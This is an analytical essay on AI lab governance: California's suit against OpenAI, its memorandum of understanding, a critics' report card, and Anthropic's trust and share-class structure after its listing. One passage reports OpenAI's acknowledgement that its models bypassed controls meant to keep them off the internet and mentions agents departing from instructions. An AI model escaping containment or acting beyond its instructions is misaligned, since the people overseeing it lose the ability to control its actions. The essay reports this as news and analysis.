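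The dispute over information reflects worse on the MOU. Paragraph 18 already entitled Bonta's office to "timely information" about OpenAI's operations through regular meetings. If the state's account is right, neither that promise nor a subpoena got the office a full list of incidents. OpenAI could answer that paragraph 18 concerns agreed agendas rather than investigations. Outsiders also cannot tell what OpenAI disclosed at the meetings.

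Bonta negotiated the MOU to protect the charity's assets and its control of the business, and he can still sue under it, so the lawsuit doesn't show that the MOU has failed. The lawsuit suggests that general consumer and nuisance law may be easier to use than an agreement about governance when an AI lab's conduct endangers outsiders.

Private groups have also sued under the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before the state sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, an education charity, joined the advocacy group Public Citizen and two other organizations in filing a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against both OpenAI entities, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. One of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, had signed Not For Private Gain's assessment of the recapitalization. The plaintiffs could not have sued under the MOU because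 they are not parties to it, and private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property.

OpenAI does not deny the attack, and in a report of 26 August it acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He also said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

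The point about other labs somewhat weakens the nuisance claim if it shows that nobody yet knows how to contain such models reliably. It is a poor answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people, because a company that tells the public its tests are secure has to be right about its own tests.

The case has barely begun. On 22 November Bonta was still explaining in his newsletter why he had filed it, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The state's claims remain allegations until OpenAI admits them or a court rules on them. OpenAI's formal answer or a motion to dismiss would appear on the San Francisco court's docket.

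### The critics' Report Card

The *OpenAI Report Card* appeared in October 2026, a year after the agreement. Its author is probably EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition of California nonprofits that had pressed for a transfer of OpenAI's charitable assets. The Report Card refers to a letter "we wrote" to Bonta in May 2026, and The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that EyesOnOpenAI sent him one that month. The likely authorship matters for weighing the grades because the coalition had opposed the deal from the start.

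The *OpenAI Report Card* grades OpenAI as having met the minimum requirements on board governance "but not the intent". OpenAI did meet the letter of the MOU, but whether it met the intent is a matter of judgment. If the attorneys general had intended most of the Foundation's directors to be separate from the PBC's, they could have required it, but they required only two.

Several of the other criticisms concern conduct that the MOU does not cover, or go further than its text:

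| Claim in the Report Card | What the MOU requires | Letter or spirit? |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation must properly staff and resource the SSC | Authority for the committee, and reasonable access to the PBC's staff and technology for the nonprofit; nothing on staffing or budget | Spirit |
| OpenAI removed safety from its mission | The PBC's mission must match the one in the nonprofit's certificate | Spirit; the deleted word was in a tax return |
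| OpenAI dissolved four safety teams | Nothing on teams | Spirit |
| Directors and executives hold stakes in OpenAI's business partners | "Robust" conflict-of-interest policies; a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board | Possibly letter |

The Report Card's claim about safety teams also has a problem with dates. According to its heading, OpenAI has dismantled the teams since it changed its mission statement, but the text spreads the four closures over roughly two years. The first team, Superalignment, closed in 2024, well before the MOU. The closure of the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack is much more troubling, and the Report Card would have been stronger if it had focused on that.

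Its most serious material concerns conflicts of interest, and much of it comes from documents disclosed in Musk's lawsuit. About two months after the MOU, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) and Adam D'Angelo (a director) held shares. Altman also has a stake worth about $1.7 billion in Helion, an energy company that has been negotiating to sell OpenAI power. Bret Taylor chairs OpenAI's board and runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner.

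None of this proves a breach. A company can have a robust conflicts policy and still sign such contracts if the people with stakes disclose them and stay out of the decision. The PBC's board also decides itself which of its members count as independent. But a judge might doubt that a policy was robust if it regularly allowed deals of this size. D'Angelo's shares are also directly relevant to whether he has an interest that "could compromise" his judgment.

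The May letter contains a better legal argument than the Report Card does. It asked Bonta to investigate the Cerebras contract and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office. Bonta had promised not to object to the recapitalization on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts. If talks with Cerebras were well advanced in October 2025, and OpenAI did not tell him about them or about the directors' shares, he could argue that OpenAI had not met that condition. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI told him. According to a press release from the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, which sent the letter, also wanted him to assess whether OpenAI's "adherence to its commitments in the MOU" was enough to guard against conflicts.

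The five indicators that Not For Private Gain published in November 2025 are a fairer standard for judging the spirit of the agreement, because they were published before anyone knew how the year would go. The group looked for directors who took their two roles seriously, a new nonprofit director with relevant expertise, a qualified chief executive for the nonprofit who was independent of the PBC, full-time staff and outside experts for the SSC, and more openness with the public. Christiano's background in AI safety meets the second indicator rather well, but the Report Card doesn't credit this when it calls his appointment the "bare minimum". OpenAI has done badly on openness, since by September 2026 it still had not published the contract that defines the SSC's approval right. The first indicator is the hardest to judge. Not For Private Gain hoped the attorneys general would require the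 SSC's reasons for important decisions to be recorded in writing at the time. If such records exist, Bonta and Jennings can demand them, but the MOU doesn't require anyone to publish them.

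## Anthropic's certificate and the Long-Term Benefit Trust agreement

California's attorney general posted his agreement with OpenAI, so outsiders can debate its terms. Anthropic's critics could order the company's certificate from Delaware, but Anthropic did not make the Trust Agreement, the contract that governs the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), public until 26 October 2026. Before then, critics had to judge whether investors could overrule the trust from the certificate and short descriptions by the company and its lawyers. Some of their inferences were right, but others no longer hold, mostly because Anthropic changed its shareholders' voting rights when it listed its shares.

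### The certificate from 2021 to 2026

| Version | What matters in it |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Creates the company and names its first public benefit |
| 2023 | Creates Class T stock for the trust |
| In force in June 2024 | Names a reworded public benefit; sets the votes needed to change the trust's powers |
| September 2026 | Merges the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one |
| November 2026, at the listing | Adds the founders' Class F and the employees' Class E stock |

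The 2021 certificate committed Anthropic to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". By 2024 the quoted phrase had become "for the long term benefit of humanity", the change Willison noticed. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance this stated purpose against stockholders' interests.

The rewording matters less than OpenAI's 2020 amendment because neither version specifies an act that an outsider could check, but it adds a time horizon. A director who wanted to hold back a profitable model could cite the long term more easily than "technological improvement", which a quick release arguably serves. The long term could also support a director who wanted to stay ahead of careless rivals. Anthropic's registration statement describes the purpose in nearly the same words as the 2024 certificate, so the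 listing did not change it.

Anthropic planned for five trustees, who would elect a growing share of the board in stages. Under the certificate, the last stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Stein-Perlman put the start of that stage in November 2024, which implies that the board determined this around March of that year.

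The trust was slow to use the powers it had. The LessWrong version of Stein-Perlman's essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that by mid-2024 only three of the five original trustees remained. Jason Matheny had left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with his work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, had left in April 2024 for a US government post. The trust had not replaced either of them.

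An empty seat on the company's board can weaken the trust more. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong contributor loops (2026) counted seven board seats on 7 October 2026. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and the president. Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that investors bought in private funding rounds, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the trust, but one had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Three of the six remaining directors were therefore the trust's, and the chief executive had the casting vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

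On the cover of its registration statement, Anthropic describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. That stays true when one of their seats is empty, so a reader has to count the directors in office to know whether the trust's directors can win a vote.

### The argument that investors could override the trust

Stein-Perlman set out his doubts in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* before he ordered the certificate. Anthropic had not disclosed how large a majority its failsafe required, so a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough of the company to change the trust on their own. The trustees would then have power only while investors liked how they used it. Anthropic cited the trust as a reason to expect the company to put safety ahead of profit, so he thought it should show that the trust could act against stockholders'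 wishes.

Stein-Perlman also worried that a loophole might let investors sue trustees for costly decisions. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, the outside lawyers who worked on the trust, had explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the Trust Agreement could be enforced by the company itself and by groups of stockholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough. He later reported that an independent person had told him such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trust breaks its own rules. He welcomed this but had not verified it.

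That explanation is probably right. The terms of a purpose trust have to name somebody who can enforce it. The minimum holding period also has an innocent use, since it stops activist investors from buying shares in order to sue at once. But the lawyers described the trustees' duty as ensuring that the company "combines its pursuit of profit" with its mission. Stockholders could argue that trustees who ignored profit altogether had broken that rule. According to the lawyers, nobody outside the company and its stockholders could argue that trustees had broken it by ignoring the mission.

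### What the certificate required before the listing

The certificate that Stein-Perlman obtained in June 2024 required a vote at the "Transfer Approval Threshold" for any amendment that modified the trust. In simplified terms, the threshold is 75% of the voting power, rising to 85% from November 2025, but the definition also allows other routes to approval. At least 75% of the board also had to approve the amendment. Stein-Perlman thought this would protect the trust well once it had elected most of the directors.

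Another clause seemed to make the supermajority pointless. As he read it, Anthropic could not take power away from the holder of Class T stock while the stock existed, and the stock would exist until the trust chose to convert it. He wrote that this reading "seems crazy" and set the clause aside because he suspected he had misunderstood it.

It makes more sense if an 85% supermajority was necessary to change the trust's powers but not enough without the trust's agreement. The 2026 reading supports this. According to loops, converting Class T stock into ordinary shares under the September certificate required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes, and no other clause let stockholders override the trust.

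But Anthropic had said that an override existed, so if the certificate did not contain it, the Trust Agreement had to. Stein-Perlman had suspected this in 2024, when he found that the certificate's thresholds fitted poorly with Anthropic's description of its failsafe. The inference was sound, and it meant that nobody could judge the trust's independence from the records filed in Delaware.

The certificate also referred to a second private contract, a "Voting Agreement". It exempted the trust's entry into this agreement from the restrictions on transferring Class T stock, which implies that the trust was a party. loops thought the agreement might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways.

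Among the trust's other powers, loops and Stein-Perlman found rights to advance notice in the certificate. Anthropic had to warn the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, for example, and give it five days' warning before a transfer of shares with at least half the votes. The trust could then act through its directors, or replace them. It could also refuse consent to a conversion of its own stock, but that is much narrower than a general power to block decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, had reported that the trust could block important company decisions, four days before Anthropic published the agreement.

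### What Anthropic published

Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its registration statement. Rijo (2026) went through them on the day of filing in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5 are certificates and bylaws, and the last two, 99.1 and 99.2, are the trust and founder agreements.

Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November and a final prospectus after it set the price. A later filing may therefore have replaced an exhibit filed in October.

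The new structure has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total while Class F exists | Yes | No set end |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
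| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes the directors in a majority of board seats | No | No expiry date |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No | After 90 days with fewer than three founders in that company |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No | A holder loses it on joining a rival |

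Popular AI (2026) explained in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust's majority of seats and the founders' 50.1% apply to different votes, so they should not be added together. The trust chooses most of the directors. The founders normally choose the rest, and they also decide the proposals that go to all stockholders.

### The founders' Class F share

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The Information also reported that the company asked its stockholders in September to approve supervoting power for the founders. The single Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose seven members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown.

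The list leaves out Ben Mann, whom Anthropic also calls a co-founder. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company as saying the description was "still fair". Anyone counting votes should therefore go by the membership of Founder LLC, not the co-founder title.

A majority of the founders still in the LLC decides how to vote the Class F share, so four of the seven are enough today. If they cannot agree, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Suppose one founder has left, the other six split three against three, and Class A stockholders vote 60% to 40% for a proposal. The Class F votes would also split 60% to 40% and the proposal would pass, so the other stockholders would decide the outcome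 when the founders deadlock.

The number of founders who have to agree falls as people leave. Class F survives with three members, and two of them would then be a majority that could decide every general vote at the company. The founder agreement, Exhibit 99.2, contains the rules on who may leave, join or be expelled, and these may matter as much as the percentage.

New shares do not dilute the founders' 50.1% share in general votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, a chip supplier, bought about $1 billion of stock on 20 November. The founders' percentage was the same afterwards.

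The seven founders cast 50.1% of the general votes through Class F, however much of Anthropic they own. Lichtenberg reported that each has about 240 million Class A shares, and that the 846.8 million Class N shares Anthropic put into its Public Benefit Fund were about 5% of the company. That implies a total of around 17 billion shares, of which the founders own roughly 10%. If they keep their pledges to give away 80% of their holdings, they will own about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the general votes.

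Management may also keep control of the votes on some donated shares. Among the exhibits, Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to charities. A proxy transfers the vote without the shares, so a charity can own stock but have no say in how Amodei votes it.

Before the listing, private investors who held voting preferred stock elected one director of their own. They lost that right in the new structure, where the general vote fills every seat that the trust does not, and Class F decides the general vote. Anthropic told buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of elections or other stockholder votes.

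### The employees' Class E stock

A month before Anthropic filed its registration statement, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would receive stock to break ties on some corporate matters. In the statement, Anthropic says this stock, Class E, votes only on "certain limited matters" and has no economic rights. Popular AI's chart of the share classes describes those matters as specified protections.

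One of them appears to be the trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the LTBT. If the founders need the employees' votes, the employees can protect the trust by withholding them, which makes Class E stock more important than its place at the end of the list suggests.

It is hard to predict whether they would. Many employees joined because of the company's mission, and they would know more than any investor about why the trustees objected to something. But many also own valuable shares, unlike the trustees, and all of them work for the people who would be asking for their votes. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board brought him back.

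The result would also depend on who holds Class E stock. According to Rijo, anyone who joins a competitor loses it, which keeps rivals' staff out of the vote. A reader would need the certificate and the employee stock terms to learn whether someone who resigns or retires also loses it. If so, management could change who votes by hiring and dismissing people.

### The trustees and their duties

In 2023 Anthropic said the trustees would serve one-year terms and elect future trustees by a vote among themselves. When Richard Fontaine became a trustee, Anthropic added that the existing trustees make the choice in consultation with the company, which gives the company influence but no vote. Because terms last only a year, the other trustees can soon remove a colleague by not re-electing them.

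The first thing to look for in Exhibit 99.1, the Trust Agreement, is whether anyone can remove a trustee mid-term, because whoever can remove trustees against their will has little need to amend anything.

In October 2026, four of the five seats were filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the chair. The others were Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Anthropic's registration statement lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have. Christiano had made a career in AI safety research, but none of these four had. Mowshowitz's view that the LTBT looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" seems fair on this evidence.

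According to Popular AI, Anthropic states in the filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence the company through the directors they choose and the advice they give. If a newspaper reports that "the trust approved" a model's release, it is more likely that directors or executives approved it.

The trustees' duty is to use those limited powers so that Anthropic balances its goals as a PBC. Anthropic says the trust works to hold the company to its mission, and the trustees own no equity, which removes the most obvious reason for favouring investors. They still have wide discretion. Trustees who think the directors are reckless could replace them, while trustees who think commercial success serves the mission could leave the same directors in place. Neither choice would plainly breach a duty to see that the company balances several goals.

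The LTBT is a purpose trust, not a charity, so attorneys general probably cannot sue its trustees the way they can sue the OpenAI Foundation's directors. If the published agreement keeps the arrangement the lawyers described in 2023, the parties that can sue the trustees are Anthropic, which they supervise, and its larger, longer-standing stockholders.

### An attempt to override the trust

Suppose that in 2027 the board has seven directors, four of them chosen by the trust, and those four vote to hold back a profitable model on safety grounds. Several large investors want to end the trust's power. Suppose also that the listed company's certificate kept the thresholds from the earlier certificate. Anthropic rewrote the certificate for the listing, so both thresholds need to be checked against the current text before anyone quotes this example as the current rule.

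Investors cannot elect other directors. Only the trust votes on its four seats, and the founders decide who fills the other three. Even if the founders and every public stockholder voted together, they would fill only three of the seven seats.

They could next try to amend the certificate. That would need approval from at least three-quarters of the seven directors, which means six. The three directors outside the trust's control would have to win over three of the trust's four, and the trust could replace any of its directors who seemed likely to join them.

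The stockholder vote would come after that. At a threshold of 85% of the general voting power:

- Investors without the founders have at most 49.9% and fail. They would also fail at 75%, or at a bare majority.
- The founders' Class F share supplies 50.1 points, which leaves 34.9 to find among the 49.9 that Class A holds. That is about 70% of the Class A votes.
- The founders own roughly a tenth of the company's shares, and at least that proportion of Class A because Class N does not vote. Counting their own shares, they would need about two-thirds of the remaining Class A votes, or somewhat fewer.

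If the percentage applies to all outstanding shares, every share that isn't voted counts against the amendment. Many small investors never vote, so unvoted shares alone could defeat it.

Winning both votes would not be enough if the trust's consent is also required, as it was for a conversion under the September certificate. Delaware law also gives a class of stock its own vote on an amendment that would harm its special rights, and the trust owns the only Class T share. A merger can sometimes avoid that vote, so it matters whether the certificate also protects Class T against mergers, as OpenAI's certificate does for its Class N stock.

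The remaining route uses the Trust Agreement and does not change the certificate. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees could together overrule the trust. A majority of the founders would cast the Class F votes, the employees would cast their Class E votes, and the investors could do little except try to persuade them. The amendment and termination clauses of Exhibit 99.1 govern what vote each group needs and whether that vote lets them reverse one decision, replace the trustees or end the trust.

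Replacing the trustees is a much shorter route because the certificate protects the holder of the Class T share, whoever controls that holder. If the founders and employees could install new trustees, those trustees could remove the directors who held back the model and give the consent that the certificate requires. The original trustees would then have lost without any breach of the certificate.

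Anthropic has planned for the possibility that its Class T stock changes hands or ceases to exist. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, quoted the company's aim of preserving "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no duty to the mission obtained the stock, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the public benefit purpose. But a duty to balance interests is a weak substitute for trustees who can dismiss directors.

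### How the earlier inferences turned out

| Inference | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody other than the trustees can override the trust | Stein-Perlman, 2024 | Right, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Amazon and Google might supply the votes | Stein-Perlman, 2024 | Wrong for general votes since the listing, because their Class N stock has none |
| Class T stock lasts until the trust gives it up | Stein-Perlman, 2024 | Right that it has no expiry date; the ways of ending it depend on the new certificate and Exhibit 99.1 |
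| Stockholders' power to enforce the agreement is a hidden override | Stein-Perlman, 2024, later largely withdrawn | Unsettled, but probably wrong |
| The override is in the Trust Agreement and not in the certificate | loops, 2026 | Sound for the September certificate; less clear now |
| Anthropic would amend the certificate again to give the founders special votes | loops, 2026 | Right |
| A Voting Agreement may limit whom the trust can appoint | loops, 2026 | Unsettled |

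Stein-Perlman correctly suspected that the trustees could be overruled, but he was wrong about who would control the override. His mistake was reasonable, because in 2024 nobody outside Anthropic knew how the company had divided its votes, and the founders' share did not yet exist. The listing changed the threat to the trust, because the people best placed to overrule the trustees are now insiders who say they share the trustees' purpose.

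Class E has made the location of the override less clear than it was in September. Stock gets its votes from a certificate, so if employees help overrule the trust by voting Class E shares, part of the override must be in the new certificate. A reader should compare its Class E clauses with the amendment clauses in Exhibit 99.1.

Rijo's list of exhibits by type includes a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement, but not the Voting Agreement. Private companies often end such contracts when they go public. A clause in one of the published agreements may confirm that the Voting Agreement has ended.

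### Protection of the mission or control by the founders

Anthropic argues that the structure keeps investors from forcing the company to take risks for money. In a filing quoted by Reuters, it describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have pledged most of their wealth to charity, and the trust can choose a majority of the board without asking them. Founder control is also common. Lichtenberg cited figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

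Critics see the same facts as a concentration of power. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, wrote that nobody would be able to outvote Dario Amodei and six other people. That is accurate for general matters but omits the board seats that the trust fills. Popular AI granted that the structure could protect long-term research but objected that a small group's judgments about safety and acceptable use might shape Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for years.

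The makeup of Anthropic's nominating committee supports the critics. The trust's majority makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts the committee from having to be independent, and Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on it. A senior manager therefore gained a formal part in choosing board candidates through a power meant to keep the board independent of management, although the committee cannot elect the trust's directors.

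Both sides are right about different dangers. The arrangement protects well against pressure from investors, because public stockholders cannot win a general vote or fill the trust's seats, but it protects much less well against a mistake by the founders. The trustees can appoint directors who will stand up to the chief executive, but if Mowshowitz is right, the founders can defeat them with employees' help.

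The balance would change if the founders left. Once Class F stock ends, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so even an investor who won every general vote could replace only some of the non-trust directors each year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Whether it does depends on who inherits the founders' part in the override. The trustees will be harder to remove than they are now if that part lapses, but if it passes to the Class A stockholders, the investors whom Stein-Perlman worried about in 2024 will have the votes for an override.

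## What the public records still leave out

Anthropic's listing made the Trust Agreement public, but other documents that would help settle what the labs are obliged to do are still private. Some are contracts or resolutions that published documents mention but don't reproduce. Others are in investigators' files or redacted in exhibits, and a few labs have a legal form that requires them to publish very little. The reason a document is private affects who could release it and how much a reader can infer until then.

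### Public documents that rely on private ones

California's memorandum of understanding (MOU) with OpenAI depends on at least four documents that OpenAI does not appear to have published. In September 2026, Anthropic's governance depended on three private contracts, and the company has since filed two of them.

| Paper | Where it comes up | What outsiders know about it | Public by December 2026? |
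|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI nonprofit board's written consent of 15 September 2024 | MOU, paragraph 9 | One quoted phrase; a summary on OpenAI's website | No known copy |
| Contract giving the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an approval right | MOU, paragraph 9 | Its purpose; California must receive a copy | No known copy |
| Support and Services Agreement | MOU, paragraph 13 | The business must serve the nonprofit free of charge | No known copy |
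| OpenAI Group PBC's Corporate Governance Guidelines | MOU, paragraph 7 | The Foundation must approve amendments | No known copy |
| Anthropic's Voting Agreement | Anthropic's September 2026 certificate | It defines "Founders"; the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is apparently a party | Not among the exhibits under that name |
| Anthropic's investors' rights agreement | The October 2026 post by loops | It may have given the investors' director extra powers | Yes, as an exhibit |
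| Anthropic's Trust Agreement | The same post | Its full text | Yes, as Exhibit 99.1 |

"No known copy" is a weaker finding than "unpublished", because a company can post a document where few people would look.

The SSC's powers come from the written consent. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), which OpenAI published a day later, describes those powers. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases, and the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release. This description supports a narrow reading of the SSC's approval right, which the MOU ties to the committee's earlier practice. But in the MOU, the California Attorney General quotes a broader phrase from the consent, which covers the safety "processes and practices" of the nonprofit "and its controlled affiliates". Readers would need both the consent and the contract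 to determine how far the approval right goes.

The Voting Agreement could matter as much at Anthropic. loops inferred that it was already in force because the certificate relied on it for a definition. NVCA (2024), the US venture capital association, publishes a template for such agreements, which usually fix the size of the board and commit stockholders to vote for particular nominees. Many also have a "drag-along" clause, which obliges the signatories to support a sale of the company once a chosen majority approves it. If the LTBT had accepted such a clause, it might have had to vote for a sale it opposed. The template is only evidence of what to look for, since Anthropic and its investors could have written something quite different.

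### Closed investigation files

The attorneys general made their decisions about OpenAI using material that outsiders have not seen. The MOU defines this material, "the Information", as everything OpenAI and its advisers gave California's attorney general or his advisers during the review. It would include whatever supported OpenAI's representation that the deal was fair to the nonprofit.

Journalists have reported some of the states' questions to OpenAI but few of its answers. Axios described Delaware's first letter. The Markup (2025) obtained California's letter of 6 December 2024, in which Deputy Attorney General Christopher Lamerdin asked about OpenAI's restructuring plan, its asset transfers and the value of its assets. He cited the clause in the nonprofit's certificate that irrevocably dedicates its assets to charity. The letter is good evidence that the state thought the clause still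 had force, but it does not show what value OpenAI put on the assets or whether California accepted it.

OpenAI's letter to California of 15 May 2025 became public. *Obsolete*'s article *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* describes it as "full of surprising admissions, denials, and attacks". But the letter is one side's argument, written to persuade an official not to act, and OpenAI's lawyers chose which facts to include.

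Some states publish their demands for documents. In *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's Office ordered OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a company in OpenAI's for-profit group, to produce documents under the state's deceptive trade practices law. A published subpoena shows which company a state is investigating and under what law, but not what the company handed over.

### Blacked-out contracts

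Anthropic blacked out some terms of the contracts it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It relied on Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, which lets a company leave out immaterial information that it treats as private or confidential. The company decides what qualifies, although the SEC's staff can ask to see the full text.

According to Rijo, Anthropic withheld the prices of its chips, the amounts of computing capacity that trigger Amazon's funding, and the revenue targets tied to Google's. The revenue targets matter for safety because Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on them, so a board that delayed a model's release might lose that money as well as the model's sales. The higher the targets are, the harder it is for directors to choose more testing, and outsiders cannot tell how high they are.

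Filings by the other party to a deal sometimes disclose what a lab's own filings leave out. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November with what its suppliers and investors had filed that year. Both sides named each other in only four of 18 relationships. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, disclosed a contract worth about $11.6 billion that the prospectus did not mention. Alphabet reported a $20 billion commitment to "a private company".

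Amazon and Google are missing from the sections on major holders and related parties partly because the rules on related parties define a company's principal holders by their voting shares, and both companies own Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock. Someone who read only those sections would miss two of the companies on which Anthropic most depends. The omission doesn't show that either relationship is small, or that Anthropic broke a disclosure rule.

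### Labs that leave few records

Research on AI governance tends to focus on companies with unusual structures. A law review article by Fan and Nguyen, for instance, compares OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Those structures produce many of the records needed for such a comparison, and several other leading labs have nothing similar.

**Google DeepMind** is part of Alphabet and has no public stockholders of its own. DeepMind Technologies, the London company that Google bought in 2014, files accounts and articles of association with Companies House, the UK company register, where anyone can read them for free. The accounts cover staff costs and income from other Alphabet companies but not decisions about model releases. UK law requires the directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, which in a wholly owned subsidiary means the parent.

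When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to an ethics board. Press reports later described a contract that would put any artificial general intelligence (AGI) DeepMind built under that board's control. Neither company is known to have published the contract. If it exists and is still in force, it might be the strongest commitment any lab has made. However, only the parties could enforce it, and they now belong to the same corporate group.

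**Meta** is a listed company, so its public records are fairly complete. They include its certificate of incorporation, which allows it to pursue any lawful business and names no public benefit. The records contain little about a duty to the public because the certificate creates none. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*.

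xAI gave up its benefit status in Nevada before it merged into SpaceX, and the AI business is now a subsidiary called SpaceXAI. Because SpaceX now files with the SEC, outsiders can learn more about the AI business's finances than before, but a parent's filings need not include a subsidiary's certificate or board minutes. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so anyone checking the parent's duties has to use Texas law and order its certificate there.

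**Safe Superintelligence**, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, has probably left the thinnest record of the four because a private US company publishes no annual accounts, charity returns or prospectus. Its best-known commitment, to build safe superintelligence and no other product, is on its website. A reader could order its certificate of incorporation from the state that registered it and check whether the purpose clause legally limits directors to that mission or allows any lawful business, in which case the commitment rests only on the website.

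### Ways to obtain an unpublished paper

| Route | Who may use it | What it can reach | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Records Act | Anyone, without giving a reason | Records held by the attorney general's office | Investigation files; privileged papers; some trade secrets |
| Delaware Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) | Citizens of Delaware | Records held by the state's Department of Justice | Investigatory files; confidential commercial information |
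| Stockholder inspection under Delaware law | Any stockholder with a proper purpose | Board minutes, papers given to directors, some contracts | The company can insist on confidentiality |
| Court exhibits | Anyone, once a court makes them public | Whatever the parties put in evidence | Sealed papers; the parties' own selection |
| A public share sale | Nobody can demand one | Certificates, bylaws and material contracts | Redactions; board resolutions usually stay private |

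The California attorney general's office has 10 days to decide whether it will release a record, and can take 14 more in unusual circumstances. The state's supreme court held in *Williams v. Superior Court* (1993) that the exemption for investigations still applies after the investigation ends, so a request for the whole OpenAI file would almost certainly fail.

A narrower request has a better chance. It could name the SSC contract, the notices of major changes and the agendas of the regular meetings, and cite the MOU paragraph for each. OpenAI had to supply these under a completed agreement, not in answer to an investigator's questions. The office might still refuse, but its reason would be informative. If it cited an exemption for the SSC contract, it probably has a copy. If it said it had no such record, OpenAI may have broken its promise to send the contract "promptly", or may not have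 signed one yet.

Delaware can refuse records requests from people who aren't citizens of the state. In October 2025 a man whose request was denied under this rule argued that it was unconstitutional, but the opinion summarized in the Delaware Department of Justice's *Archived Posts From* (2025) found no violation. The US Supreme Court had upheld a similar Virginia rule in 2013. A researcher in another state would need a Delaware citizen to make the request.

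The exemption for investigatory files is broad. In September 2025 the Delaware Department of Justice decided that the state police could withhold a report of the requester's own verbal complaint. In February 2026 it allowed them to withhold traffic incident records (Delaware Department of Justice, *Archived Posts From*, 2026). But not every record connected with an investigation is exempt. The Delaware Department of Justice (2026) found in October that the City of Dover had violated the law by withholding a report involving investigations of two city officials. The department issues these opinions and also holds the OpenAI file, so a requester who disagreed with a refusal might have to go to court for an independent decision.

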